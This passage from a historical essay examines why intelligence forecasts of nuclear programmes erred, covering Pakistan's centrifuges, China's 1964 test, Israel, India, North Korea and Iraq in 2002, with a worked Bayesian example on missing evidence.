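Spying does not fully explain the error in the American forecast. Even if it saved the Soviets two years, which is a generous estimate, they would have tested a bomb without it in August 1951, still almost two years before the forecast date of mid-1953.

### A method the Americans abandoned

The gas centrifuge made it much easier for later newcomers to produce the material. A centrifuge spins a gas containing uranium at very high speed, which pushes the heavier atoms outwards and leaves more of the lighter ones, the kind a bomb needs, near the middle. Each machine separates only a little, so engineers connect many of them in a cascade.

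The wartime American project tried centrifuges but dropped them because they kept breaking down, and chose gaseous diffusion, which needed enormous plants. The Soviets kept working on the centrifuge with the help of German and Austrian prisoners, one of whom, Gernot Zippe, helped develop a simple, reliable machine. The Americans learned of it by bringing Zippe to Washington in 1957, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). They then hired him to repeat his work at the University of Virginia. Using the Soviet design, a team of at most 15 people at the company Union Carbide built a working cascade within 15 months.

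In this case the United States was the follower, and it moved quickly. The episode also shows a risk in skipping the methods a leader abandoned. A country that ruled out everything the Americans abandoned in the 1940s would have missed what became the cheapest way to enrich uranium.

Union Carbide's analysts reported in 1960 that a small secret centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult" to build. It would fit in a modest building and need about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or even thousands for a diffusion plant. In 1964 they estimated how long different kinds of country would take to build a centrifuge plant, with and without technical knowledge of American work, and these estimates are the nearest thing to a direct measurement of the follower's advantage.

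| Type of country | Examples the company gave in 1960 | Years without knowledge of American work | Years with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | Germany, Sweden | 8 | 5 |
| Intermediate | Israel, Brazil | About 9 | About 7 |
| Non-industrial | Cuba, Egypt | Could not do it | About 9, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

A company's engineers estimated that knowledge of the American work would save industrial countries three years out of eight, and intermediate ones two out of nine. They expected the countries with the most engineers to gain the most time. The poorest countries would also need foreign advisers and equipment. In 1960 the same company had given shorter times of five, six and a half and eight years.

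The US Atomic Energy Commission worried that the West Germans and the Dutch were developing centrifuges openly, and one of its officials thought 20 to 30 other countries had the skills to do the same. The Commission proposed that the two governments make the technology secret and control exports, but a metallurgist from Pakistan later obtained the technology.

### How Pakistan got the centrifuge

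A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for URENCO, a British, Dutch and West German enrichment consortium. According to the Acronym Institute, he left in 1976 with stolen centrifuge designs and a list of 100 companies that supplied parts and materials. Khan later said that his knowledge of European manufacturers had been "an asset" and that he had working prototypes within two years.

The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010) describes what American intelligence expected of Pakistan. In August 1974 analysts thought Pakistan would not have nuclear weapons before 1980, and then only with "extensive foreign assistance". In December 1975 they thought it could have a weapon as early as 1978 if it obtained a plant for extracting plutonium, which it was trying to buy from France. France decided against the sale in 1978. That April, the CIA judged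 that even a very crude Pakistani device was "probably many years away", and that the odds were against Pakistan going nuclear, perhaps for the next decade or longer.

Khan's buyers had already made considerable progress. British customs officials noticed a pattern of suspicious purchases the same year, and by January 1979 American intelligence expected Pakistan to test a uranium bomb by 1983, or more likely 1984. In nine months, the estimate had shortened from perhaps a decade or more to about five years. Pakistan had enough enriched uranium for a weapon by 1983, seven years after Khan left URENCO. In 1964, Union Carbide had estimated that an intermediate country that knew about American work would take about seven years.

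Analysts had concentrated on plutonium. They knew a country might build centrifuges in secret, but thought it "highly unlikely" that they would see no sign of it, and did not discuss whether the sign might come too late. By some accounts, they also dismissed Pakistan's ability to enrich uranium. They had been right in 1974 that Pakistan would need extensive foreign help, which it got from a thief who had a list of suppliers.

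The theft did not include the Dutch designs that stopped centrifuges from vibrating until they crashed, so Khan's team had to solve that problem itself. Pakistan also needed inverters, the electrical devices that power the machines. Britain tried to block their export in November 1978, but the Wilson Center judges that this was too little, too late, and Pakistan soon learned to make its own. By then, American intelligence thought further controls could only "marginally complicate" the programme.

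China may also have helped Pakistan. The National Security Archive's *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates* (2013) describes a 1983 estimate that raised the possibility that China had supplied a fairly complete package of proven design information. That would have spared Pakistan much of the work that the Livermore physicists did.

After 1979, American estimates of Pakistan's enrichment were good, but estimates of its arsenal were far too high. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* reports that State Department intelligence thought in 1981 that Pakistan could probably make a workable device, but would lack the material for a test until 1983. In July 1982, American intelligence agencies projected that Pakistan could have five to ten uranium weapons and five to ten plutonium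 weapons by the end of 1986. Pakistan barely had one weapon in 1987, and it had none that a fighter jet could deliver until 1995.

The usual account of Pakistan as a newcomer that analysts underestimated depends on which milestone is used. The CIA's April 1978 forecast of "many years away" was badly wrong if measured by the date when Pakistan had enough uranium for a weapon, but about right if measured by the date of its first usable weapon. The reasoning was poor either way, because the analysts thought that losing the French plant would sharply reduce Pakistan's chances.

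### Kemp's argument against relying on export controls

Pakistan needed imports, which gave other governments some chance to stop it. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer who had advised the US State Department, argues that this chance has largely gone. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and he says ordinary manufacturing tools have since improved so much that nearly every state can build one without foreign help or controlled goods. He adds that small centrifuge plants are very hard to detect. He concludes that controls on technology cannot be enough, and that governments should address the reasons states want a bomb.

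He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that his team had studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. More than a dozen countries developed the technology independently. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he considers it "misguided" to think that, outside a few advanced countries, a state's ability to make nuclear arms depends on what it can import. That belief assumes a bottleneck, as did the one about Soviet uranium. In an earlier paper, quoted in *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), he put the number of countries that had built or acquired centrifuges at twenty or more.

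Some of the countries that succeeded independently, such as Italy and Sweden, were advanced industrial states, so their success is weak evidence about poorer ones. Kemp also measures whether a country could build centrifuges, which is only one stage on the way to a bomb. He accepts that a state must still know how to run a research programme, which is hard. He says that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed for lack of this skill, and that controls can make such weaknesses worse. Even on his account, then, controls may delay the states least able to manage without imports.

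Other researchers expected newcomers to get around export controls by trading with one another. Braun and Chyba called such networks "proliferation rings" and warned that, if left unchecked, they would make the controls pointless. Khan's network fits the description. The Carnegie Endowment's *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005) describes a web of experts, suppliers and front companies that helped Iran, Libya and North Korea.

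The three customers got very different results. Libya bought everything in Khan's catalogue, but inspectors who arrived after it gave up its programme in 2003 found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Iran kept its centrifuge programme largely secret until 2002, but needed 25 years of nuclear work before it began accumulating uranium enriched to 20 percent, which is below weapons grade. North Korea revealed a working centrifuge plant in 2010. Khan may not have sold all three the same things, and they faced different outside pressure, but the differences in their results are too large for supply alone to explain.

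### Why later programmes took longer

Nuclear programmes begun from 1970 onwards were much slower on average than earlier ones, and most of them failed. They should have been quicker if knowledge and equipment were becoming easier to get. Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, rejects the usual explanations for the slowdown. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, at least 20 years after the slowdown began. Poverty does not explain it either, since China built a bomb in the 1960s despite famine, while Iraq and Libya failed despite their oil money.

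He instead blames bad management, specifically a failure to respect scientists' professional independence. Scientists work well on such projects when they have enough resources, control their own work and believe in the goal. But leaders of states with weak institutions tend to rely on threats and rewards, and their officials learn to hide problems and shift blame.

His main example is Iraq, where Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel took over the nuclear programme in 1987. Kamel asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long he needed to get the first machine running. Obeidi thought he needed two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the rotor cracked on its first test run. After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had not produced any weapons-grade uranium.

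McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), in *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable Reviews, Vol. VI, No. 3*, debate this explanation with Hymans. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist, objects that Soviet leaders also exercised power personally and arbitrarily, yet their programme was the second fastest in history. China succeeded too. Gaurav Kampani, another reviewer, argues that Saddam largely left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987 and that they still achieved little. He puts more weight on Iraq's weak industry and shortage of skilled staff, and asks why the same government succeeded with missiles and chemical weapons.

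Hymans replies that institutions create tendencies that exceptional people can overcome. In China, General Nie Rongzhen shielded the nuclear scientists from political interference, and the Soviet physicists kept much of their professional independence in a police state. His reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because one can always credit a fast programme in a badly governed state to a good manager.

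Fuhrmann also names the ten states that scored lowest on the government capacity index Hymans used. Comparing them with the other seven states on Hymans's list gives a rough test.

| States pursuing a bomb | Programmes | Succeeded | Average years to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low government capacity | 10 | 4 | 16.5 |
| Higher government capacity | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |

Moving the Soviet Union into the low group, where Fuhrmann thinks it belongs, changes the averages to 14 and 7 years. The gap is still large, but Hymans calls his own index very crude. Eight of the ten low-scoring states also started in 1970 or later, so the table cannot fully separate the effect of poor government from that of a late start. Only two higher-scoring states started late, and of those, South Africa succeeded and South Korea gave up.

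Fuhrmann and Hymans also disagree about foreign help. Fuhrmann has argued that even peaceful nuclear assistance makes it easier for states to build weapons. Hymans thinks that well-run programmes gain a great deal from help, while badly run ones gain far less and may even be set back by it. In Yugoslavia, for example, many of the scientists trained through foreign programmes had emigrated by the time Josip Broz Tito ordered a bomb after India's 1974 test. Fuhrmann doubts that this was common, but Hymans cites statistical work by Alexander Montgomery that supports his view. Union Carbide's estimates also fit Hymans's view, since the countries best able to use the knowledge were expected to gain the most from it.

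The slower programmes are consistent with a follower's advantage, because differences between countries can outweigh it. Pakistan took longer than France did, but it would probably have taken longer still without Khan's stolen designs.

Outside help speeds up a follower most when it removes whatever is holding the follower back. Pakistan lacked a way to enrich uranium, and stolen centrifuge plans gave it one. The Soviet Union was short of uranium and refined metal, so stolen physics helped it less. A follower also needs people who can test the borrowed knowledge, adapt it and repair what breaks, and leaders who will listen when those people report a problem. Pakistan's engineers solved a vibration problem that the stolen plans had left open, while Libya had nobody who could assemble its centrifuges and make them work.

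Forecasters find these conditions hard to judge. The political scientist Sagan says technical studies of how fast countries could make bomb material too often leave out the political factors that speed up or slow down the work. But including these factors does not guarantee a better forecast. CIA analysts correctly judged Libya "highly unlikely" to get the bomb within ten years, citing its poor leadership and lack of coherent planning. In April 1978 they used similar reasoning about Pakistan, citing its lack of scientific know-how, money problems and political uncertainty, while Khan's team was assembling the parts for an enrichment plant.

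## Looking for the wrong signs in China, India, Israel and North Korea

Pakistan's centrifuges surprised American analysts who had been watching its search for plutonium. China had surprised them in much the same way fourteen years earlier, although nobody then doubted that it wanted a bomb. Forecasters also thought that India, Israel and North Korea might well get one, but misjudged when or how. They were watching for a sign they expected from any programme, such as a reactor, test preparations or a test, but the programme either went ahead without that sign or showed it too late.

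### China: waiting for plutonium

In September 1960 American agencies wrote that China "almost certainly has started a weapons program", according to the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005). They had much more trouble predicting the date of its first test, as *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) shows. In 1962 they thought that China could test a plutonium device by early 1963 but would probably take longer, perhaps by several years. A CIA draft at the end of that year made a similar forecast. The Air Force dissented, correctly predicting a test in 1963 or 1964, but the agencies shelved the draft to wait for more evidence.

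In the spring of 1963, U-2 spy planes photographed a small reactor at Baotou in northern China. This gave analysts a date from which to count the months China would need to make plutonium. All four existing nuclear powers had used plutonium in their first tests, but with so few cases, Laplace's rule would still have given a one-in-six chance that the fifth country would use uranium.

Analysts knew that China might make a bomb from uranium. In the CIA's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62* (1962), they suspected that a building at Lanzhou was a gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium, but they believed that it was unfinished and probably could not make weapon-grade uranium before 1965. In July 1963 they also thought it too small to produce enough uranium for a test. They forecast a plutonium test in early 1964 at the earliest, and the CIA (1963) added that a normal number of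 difficulties would delay it to late 1964 or 1965.

A year later, US intelligence agencies had better photographs but made a worse forecast. Pictures taken on 6–9 August 1964 convinced them that a site near Lop Nor, in western China, was for nuclear tests. It had a 325-foot tower, and workers were building bunkers nearby. In the CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), a Special National Intelligence Estimate dated 26 August, the agencies judged that the site could be ready in about two months. But on balance they expected no test before the end of the year, because they could not see where China would get the plutonium.

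The agencies based their estimate on the reactor at Baotou. It was still under construction in September 1963 and looked complete in March 1964, so it had probably started no earlier than the end of 1963. A device would take at least another 18 months, which put the earliest date at mid-1965. China might have had a second reactor, begun with Soviet help, and the agencies had photographed only about half of the possible sites. They considered a second reactor unlikely but "clearly not impossible".

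The analysts also wrote that it was "incongruous" to bring a test site so close to readiness without a device to test. They explained this by noting that Lop Nor was very remote, that other Chinese weapons projects had progressed unevenly, and that China's leaders would want the site ready early to avoid a last-minute delay. Each explanation was reasonable, but together they let the analysts discount the state of the test site, which was their best evidence.

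In September the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, told an American diplomat that China could test "at almost any time now". CIA analysts replied that the weight of the evidence pointed to a date after 1964, unless China had a reactor they hadn't discovered. Some State Department officials were less sure, partly because the department's China specialist, Allen Whiting, expected a test soon. On 29 September the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, announced that an explosion "might occur in the near future".

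On 15 October 1964, the day before China's nuclear test, the CIA's scientific intelligence office withdrew its August judgment. In *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, Chamberlain (1964) reported that a second look at the Baotou photographs had shown enough electrical equipment in place by March 1963 to run the reactor, which might therefore have started earlier than the analysts had thought. He wrote that a test could come at any time, and would in any case come within six to eight months.

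Chamberlain's forecast was better than the August one, but the date of the Baotou reactor had nothing to do with the bomb. The US Air Force found highly enriched uranium in debris from the explosion. The uranium had come from Lanzhou, which Chamberlain had ruled out the day before the test because the plant was "only partially complete". More than two weeks after the test, State Department analysts still thought that Lanzhou had not run long enough to supply the device, but could name no other source. The Defense Intelligence Agency settled on Lanzhou later in November. In the CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1965), the agencies admitted "serious gaps" in their information.

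Two decades later, the panel that used the phrase "prejudice toward continuity" in its 1983 study of failed judgments published a general review, "The Hazards of Single-Outcome Forecasting", in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. The CIA's *Senior Review Panel Review of Estimates* (1984) lists the panel's members as a former ambassador, a retired general, a former assistant secretary of state and a scientist. The panel argued that analysts who commit themselves to one most likely outcome tend to expect existing trends to continue. The agency quickly took up the lesson in a new course that, according to the CIA's *Intelligence Successes and Failures* (1984), taught analysts to challenge their assumptions and project several outcomes.

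This advice would have helped only partly in August 1964, because the analysts did consider other outcomes. They discussed a second reactor and material from abroad, and said a test might come that year. But they did not consider that a plant they had already found, at Lanzhou, might be working. Listing alternatives does not protect against an assumption they all share, in this case that the plant was unfinished.

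### Israel: a programme without a test

In July 1958 American analysts thought that Israel would begin a weapons programme if it could get the materials. They did not know that it was already building Dimona with French help. In October the State Department asked its embassies in Western Europe to look for information about French nuclear work, but it was interested in the French bomb and possible joint European projects, not in French help to Israel.

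The January 1961 post-mortem blamed the agencies for failing to connect the reports they had, but its writers already knew what those reports meant. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, warns in work published by the Center for the Study of Intelligence that people who know how something turned out cannot accurately reconstruct what they would have thought beforehand. He concludes that analysts overestimate the quality of their judgments and their critics underestimate it.

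Inquiries also tend to assume that there were signs to find. Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026) question this in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*. They used language-processing software to search American diplomatic cables from the 1970s for unusual changes before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the Iranian Revolution. There were signs at Dimona, though some were ambiguous.

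Once the agencies knew about Dimona, they forecast its schedule well. The CIA's *Nuclear Weapons and Delivery Capabilities of Free World Countries* (1961) estimated that Israel could have a first device in 1966–67 if it had decided to build one. Israel had its first weapons in about 1967. The forecast depended on Israel building a larger plutonium extraction plant than the pilot plant the analysts knew of, and the agencies then spent much of the decade unsure whether it had.

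They were less successful in describing how Israel would become a nuclear power. In the same estimate they called it "highly unlikely" that any country would stockpile weapons of its own design without testing them first, unless it had received the detailed design of a weapon someone else had tested. They considered Israel's lack of space for tests a considerable obstacle. They expected a newcomer to reveal itself by testing, as every nuclear power had done until then.

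Israel has never declared a test. By 1966 analysts believed it had imported enough uranium free of international controls to make a few weapons. In the CIA's *Prospects for Further Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (August 1974), the agencies stated that Israel had already produced nuclear weapons. They based this on its large and partly secret uranium purchases, its ambiguous work on enrichment, and its expensive missile that made most sense with a nuclear warhead. They expected Israel not to test or confirm the weapons unless the country's existence was in grave danger. They also now wrote that a covert programme did not absolutely need a test.

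That was about seven years after Israel's first weapons. Expecting a test may not have caused the delay, since the analysts also lacked proof that Israel was extracting plutonium. But Israel still has no confirmed nuclear test, so a forecaster who waited for one would have missed its weapons.

### India: the promise of six months' warning

British intelligence followed India's nuclear work more closely than most. As *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* recounts, the Joint Intelligence Committee reported in 1963 that India had probably not committed itself to a bomb but was keeping the possibility in mind. In July 1965 the committee thought India could test a device within 12 to 18 months of deciding to. Its officials believed India's relations with China would give them advance warning of a decision, and they told ministers in 1969 that India was unlikely to start a weapons programme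 within five years unless it had reason to expect a large Chinese attack.

In the same 1969 report they promised "six months' warning of an atmospheric test", and more warning of a full-scale underground test. They had seen no signs of preparation. But they added that if India wanted only to show that it could set off a device, it could do so at short notice and probably hide the preparations for some time.

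The British understood India's likely route better over time. In 1971 the Foreign Office concluded that India had rejected nuclear weapons but had kept the option of explosions for peaceful purposes, such as moving earth. In late December 1973 the Joint Intelligence Committee wrote that India was very well placed to make a simple device and might develop "nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes".

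India exploded a nuclear device underground on 18 May 1974 and called the test peaceful. British officials had described this kind of test less than five months earlier, but ministers did not get the six months' warning promised in the 1969 report. That promise had not covered a small demonstration. But the report's readers most needed to know whether India might test without warning, and the answer appeared only as an exception to a reassuring rule.

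American agencies missed the test too. In 1961 they had expected India to start a programme only if China exploded a bomb first and became more aggressive, which was broadly right, but in 1974 they did not know when India would test. An official American post-mortem that July attributed the failure to the low priority the agencies had given India and to poor communication between collectors and analysts of intelligence. The January 1961 review of Dimona had reached a similar conclusion.

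In August 1974, after the test, the Americans thought that India would probably go on to make weapons secretly, and could have a small stockpile by 1976 if it chose. The British thought that India would not catch up with even the weakest nuclear power in the foreseeable future. The British judgment held up better, because India did not decide on an arsenal until 1989. The Americans had mistaken the test for the start of a weapons programme.

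### India in 1998

Twenty-four years later India surprised the Americans again, and this time they had far less excuse. The Bharatiya Janata Party won power in March 1998. It had campaigned on using the nuclear option, according to *In Search of Real Time Answers*, an opinion article in The New York Sun. India held five nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May. Richard Shelby, who chaired the Senate's intelligence committee, called the surprise a colossal failure of American intelligence, according to Outlook India.

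American officials had relied on satellite photographs of the test site and on reassuring conversations with Indian diplomats. In late 1995 satellites had shown preparations at the same site, and American diplomats had talked India out of testing. But when the Americans confronted the Indians with this evidence, they also taught them what the satellites could see. In 1998 Indian engineers hid their preparations and timed their work to avoid the satellites.

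The CIA's director, George Tenet, asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to review the failure. Jeremiah reported in June that both intelligence officers and policymakers had assumed the new Indian government would behave as an American one would and not risk sanctions to keep a campaign promise. He recommended that the agencies bring in outside experts to challenge such assumptions. The CIA's 1984 course had already warned analysts about this bias, called mirror-imaging, but the warning was not enough to prevent the error.

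### North Korea: four years that lasted six months

When Donald Trump took office in January 2017, officials reportedly told him that he had at least four years to stop North Korea from developing a missile that could hit an American city with a nuclear warhead. Good Authority cites the *New York Times* for this figure. According to WRAL, officials later said that intelligence agencies had assumed North Korea would need about as long to solve rocketry problems as other countries had during the Cold War, and had underestimated its use of modern computer modelling and foreign expertise.

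North Korea launched its first intercontinental missile on 4 July 2017. In November it launched one that, by most outside estimates, could reach any city in the United States. The agencies had based their timetable on older programmes, as the analysts of 1947 had based theirs on the American bomb project, but they had not allowed for what a follower can borrow.

The four-year estimate was badly wrong if it was about the first flight of a missile with the necessary range. But the test flights did not show publicly that a warhead would survive its return through the atmosphere, as it must to hit a city. If the estimate was about a complete and reliable weapon, it may have been less wrong than the headlines suggested.

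Good Authority argues that critics of the 2017 forecast count only one kind of warning. The agencies had warned for decades that North Korea would be able to reach the American mainland around then.

### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning is notice, usually years ahead, that an actor is moving toward a capability. Tactical warning is notice that a particular event, such as a test or launch, is about to happen. An agency can succeed at one and fail at the other.

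| Case | Strategic warning | Tactical warning |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1964 | Yes, from 1960 at the latest | Mixed. The August estimate expected no test that year, but Rusk announced on 29 September that one might be near |
| Israel, about 1967 | Yes, but only from December 1960, almost three years after construction began | No declared test to warn of |
| India, 1974 | Partly. The British described a "peaceful" explosion as possible in 1971 and 1973 | None |
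| India, 1998 | Yes. India had tested before and the governing party had campaigned on the issue | None |
| North Korea, 2017 | Yes, decades ahead | None. Officials reportedly expected at least four more years |

Of the two, strategic warning has been much more reliable in these cases, partly because it is easier. A forecaster who says that a determined country will eventually succeed only has to wait. A warning with no date is almost impossible to refute, so it deserves little credit. The warnings about North Korea deserve more because, according to Good Authority, they were also roughly right about the timing.

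With years of warning, a government can negotiate a treaty, offer a country protection or change its own defences. With a few weeks it can do much less, but it can still prepare other governments. Rusk's announcement made the Chinese test less dramatic, and Burr reports that no panic followed in East Asia outside Taiwan, possibly because American officials had prepared opinion there. The formal estimate was that a test was unlikely before 1965, but the analysts had been careful not to rule one out, so Rusk could act on the possibility.

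### When a missing sign is evidence

Analysts in August 1964 had not found a second Chinese reactor, and they treated this as a reason to think that there wasn't one. Whether that is good reasoning depends on how likely they would have been to find it. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes the dependence exact:

P(explanation, given the evidence) = P(explanation) × P(evidence, if the explanation is true) ÷ P(evidence)

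Suppose an analyst starts with three explanations of China's position. The analyst sees a 50 percent chance that Baotou is China's only source of fissile material, in which case China will have none before mid-1965. The analyst also sees a 25 percent chance that a second reactor is already working and a 25 percent chance that a uranium plant is.

The photographs cover half of the places where a reactor could stand, so if a second reactor exists, there is a 50 percent chance that they miss it. If there is no second reactor, they will not show one, regardless of any work on uranium.

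The analyst also knows that the test site is almost ready. Suppose the chance of this is 80 percent if China has material for a bomb, and 20 percent if it has none and is simply building early. She multiplies across each row and divides each product by their total, 0.40.

| Explanation | Starting chance | Chance of finding no second reactor | Chance that the site is nearly ready | Product | Revised chance |
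|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baotou is the only source | 0.50 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 25 percent |
| A second reactor is working | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 25 percent |
| A uranium plant is working | 0.25 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 50 percent |

The chance that China already has another source of material rises from 50 to 75 percent. Taken alone, the failure to find a reactor in the photographs would lower the chance of a reactor from 25 to 14 percent and raise the chance of a uranium plant from 25 to 29 percent. The uranium figure would rise because the search makes a reactor less likely but provides no evidence about uranium.

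The agencies' conclusion follows from two further steps, neither of which came from the photographs of possible reactor sites. If the analyst rules out uranium, as the agencies did, she deletes the last row. The two remaining products are equal, so the chance that China has another source falls to 50 percent. If she then decides that the Chinese would build the test site early whether or not they had material, she replaces the 0.2 with 0.8, and the chance falls to 20 percent, which is close to the agencies' "unlikely".

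All these numbers are invented. An analyst in 1964 could fairly have objected that 25 percent was too high for a plant that looked unfinished. If she had given uranium only 5 percent and moved the other 20 points to Baotou, the same calculation would have produced a 50 percent chance of another source. She could also have objected that the cameras probably had a better than even chance of seeing a reactor, because the agencies had photographed most of the places where they already suspected nuclear work. If that chance had been 95 percent, the probability of a second reactor would have fallen to about 3 percent, and the failure to see one would have been strong evidence against it. That failure would still have been no evidence about Lanzhou, since photographs of the outside of that plant did not show that it was running.

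The calculation is shorter for a single sign that never appears without a programme. If d is the chance of seeing the sign when the programme exists, not seeing it multiplies the odds that the programme exists by 1 − d. Even odds become 1 to 2 if d is 50 percent and 1 to 20 if d is 95 percent, and they do not change if d is zero.

The chance of seeing a sign was low in most of these cases, and forecasters sometimes had enough information to know this. Israel did not need to test, so the absence of a test was almost no evidence that it had no bomb. The British had written in 1969 that India could probably hide preparations for a small demonstration, so seeing no preparations should not have reassured them. In 1998 the Indians knew what the satellites would look for, so the chance of seeing a sign was lower than in 1995.

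The value of d also depends on how long agencies have been watching. In August 1974 American agencies judged that signs of a secret programme were "virtually certain to reach the outside world", though they expected the information to be intermittent and inconclusive. These judgements are compatible, because a programme that is nearly certain to leak within ten years may have only a small chance of leaking in any one month. The absence of signs is therefore weak evidence against a programme after a month but strong evidence after ten years.

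The CIA's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes three series of regular reports between 1974 and 1976 in which analysts used Bayes' rule to estimate the chances of a North Vietnamese offensive, a war between China and the Soviet Union, and a war between Israel and the Arab states. Readers received the reports well, but the analysts recorded many limitations and reservations. A first bomb is harder to forecast than any of these events. Armies mobilise often enough for an analyst to learn what preparations usually look like, but only a few countries have ever built a bomb, and they did not all do it the same way.

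It would also be a mistake to ignore missing signs altogether, because analysts could then never conclude that a country had no weapons programme. The agencies were right in the 1960s to think that Canada and Italy were not building bombs, and the absence of suspicious activity in two open, allied countries was good evidence for this. If analysts could expect to detect nine in ten programmes in such countries, seeing nothing cut the odds of a programme to a tenth of what they had been. Analysts made the opposite mistake with Iraq in 2002, when they treated missing signs as proof that the government was hiding something.

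## How one missed programme distorts the next estimate

American agencies were quick to suspect concealment in 2002 partly because Iraq had fooled them before. In November 1990 they had detected no coordinated weapons programme and judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War of 1991 they learned that Iraq had been working on several methods of enriching uranium at once, and had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had thought. This account comes from the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's 2005 report on the agencies' mistakes.

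The agencies had clearly missed the scale of the programme, but they may have been nearly right about the date. Iraq had built only four centrifuges by 1990 and had made no weapons-grade uranium. War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* argues that Saddam Hussein would most likely have acquired nuclear weapons if he had not invaded Kuwait. The war stopped him, so nobody can say whether he would have got them before the late 1990s.

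Iraq admitted to its enrichment work only in the summer of 1991, after international inspectors confronted it with evidence, and it concealed much of the centrifuge programme until Hussein Kamel, who had run it, defected in 1995. American analysts concluded from this that Iraq always had more than they could detect.

### The estimate of October 2002

For about ten years this lesson made analysts suspicious, but they did not claim that Iraq had restarted its programme. They thought Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a weapon. In 1997 they had no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted the programme, but could not rule it out. In December 2000 they still saw no major steps towards doing so.

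In March 2001, US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while the Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were more likely for artillery rockets. In the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, most agencies called the tubes and other purchases "compelling evidence" that Iraq was reviving its enrichment work. They expected Iraq to have a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade if nobody stopped it. They also wrote that they were seeing only a portion of Iraq's weapons work, citing what they had learned after the Gulf War. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, calling the evidence inadequate.

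The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Investigators then found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991, had no stockpiles of biological weapons, and had no substantial stocks of chemical ones.

The tubes Iraq was seeking had the same dimensions and alloy as those in rockets it had declared to inspectors in 1996. They were also poorly suited to centrifuges. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges built from them to make one bomb a year, and it was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000, more than any newcomer had ever run. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused in September 2002 because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

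Analysts also treated evidence against their theory as evidence for it. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, Army analysts called this "a poorly disguised cover story". In a memo, the CIA took "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors as a sign that Iraq had hidden its biological production units well.

The surprise of 1991 did justify treating a lack of signs as weaker evidence against an Iraqi programme, but not as evidence for one.

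### Jervis on overlearning and plausibility

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University who studied the failure for the US government, calls this reaction "overlearning". He writes in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that people who have been proved wrong take care not to repeat the mistake and so are likely to make the opposite one. The WMD Commission found direct evidence of this in an official review, which recorded that during 2002 analysts feared "a surprise similar to the one in 1991".

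Jervis thinks the agencies were wrong mainly because their conclusion was so plausible, and that overlearning mattered less. Saddam had used chemical weapons, had sought nuclear ones, had the money and technicians to try again, and had no obvious reason to obstruct inspectors if he had nothing to hide. In fact, he wanted to look armed to deter Iran and keep power at home. His scientists would not account for some missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of his palaces and were afraid of his anger. Jervis doubts that this explanation would have persuaded many people before the war.

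He therefore concludes that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have changed their conclusion. He writes that the evidence was good enough to find against Saddam in a civil suit but not to convict him in a criminal trial. The commission agreed that the suspicion was reasonable but thought the agencies could have come much closer to the truth. The commission has the better case on the tubes, since analysts could have answered that question with a set of rocket drawings.

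Many people blame political pressure instead. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the agencies' public assessments were fairly reasonable until 2002, when the Bush administration was preparing for war. Another Carnegie article (2005) describes an analyst in Iraq who lost his post after pressing the CIA to reconsider its claims about chemical weapons. The CIA had no official presence in Iraq before the war, so this probably happened after the invasion, too late to have affected the estimate. It does suggest how the agency treated dissent.

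Jervis uses comparisons to challenge the claim that political pressure caused the error. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had weapons programmes. American analysts resisted heavy pressure to link Saddam with al Qaeda, so they could disappoint the White House. The CIA formed its mistaken view of the tubes in the spring of 2001, before there was much pressure.

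The surprise of 1991 could not have produced the 2002 estimate on its own, or the agencies would have announced a revived programme in the mid-1990s. It probably lowered the standard of proof, which made little difference until an ambiguous piece of evidence turned up.

Jervis suspects that politics mattered more at the end. Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, found no programmes and saw the tubes being made into rockets, yet neither American nor British intelligence reconsidered. In *The mother of all post-mortems*, Jervis (2017) conjectures that American intelligence officers knew by then that war was coming whatever they wrote, and stopped doing serious work on the question.

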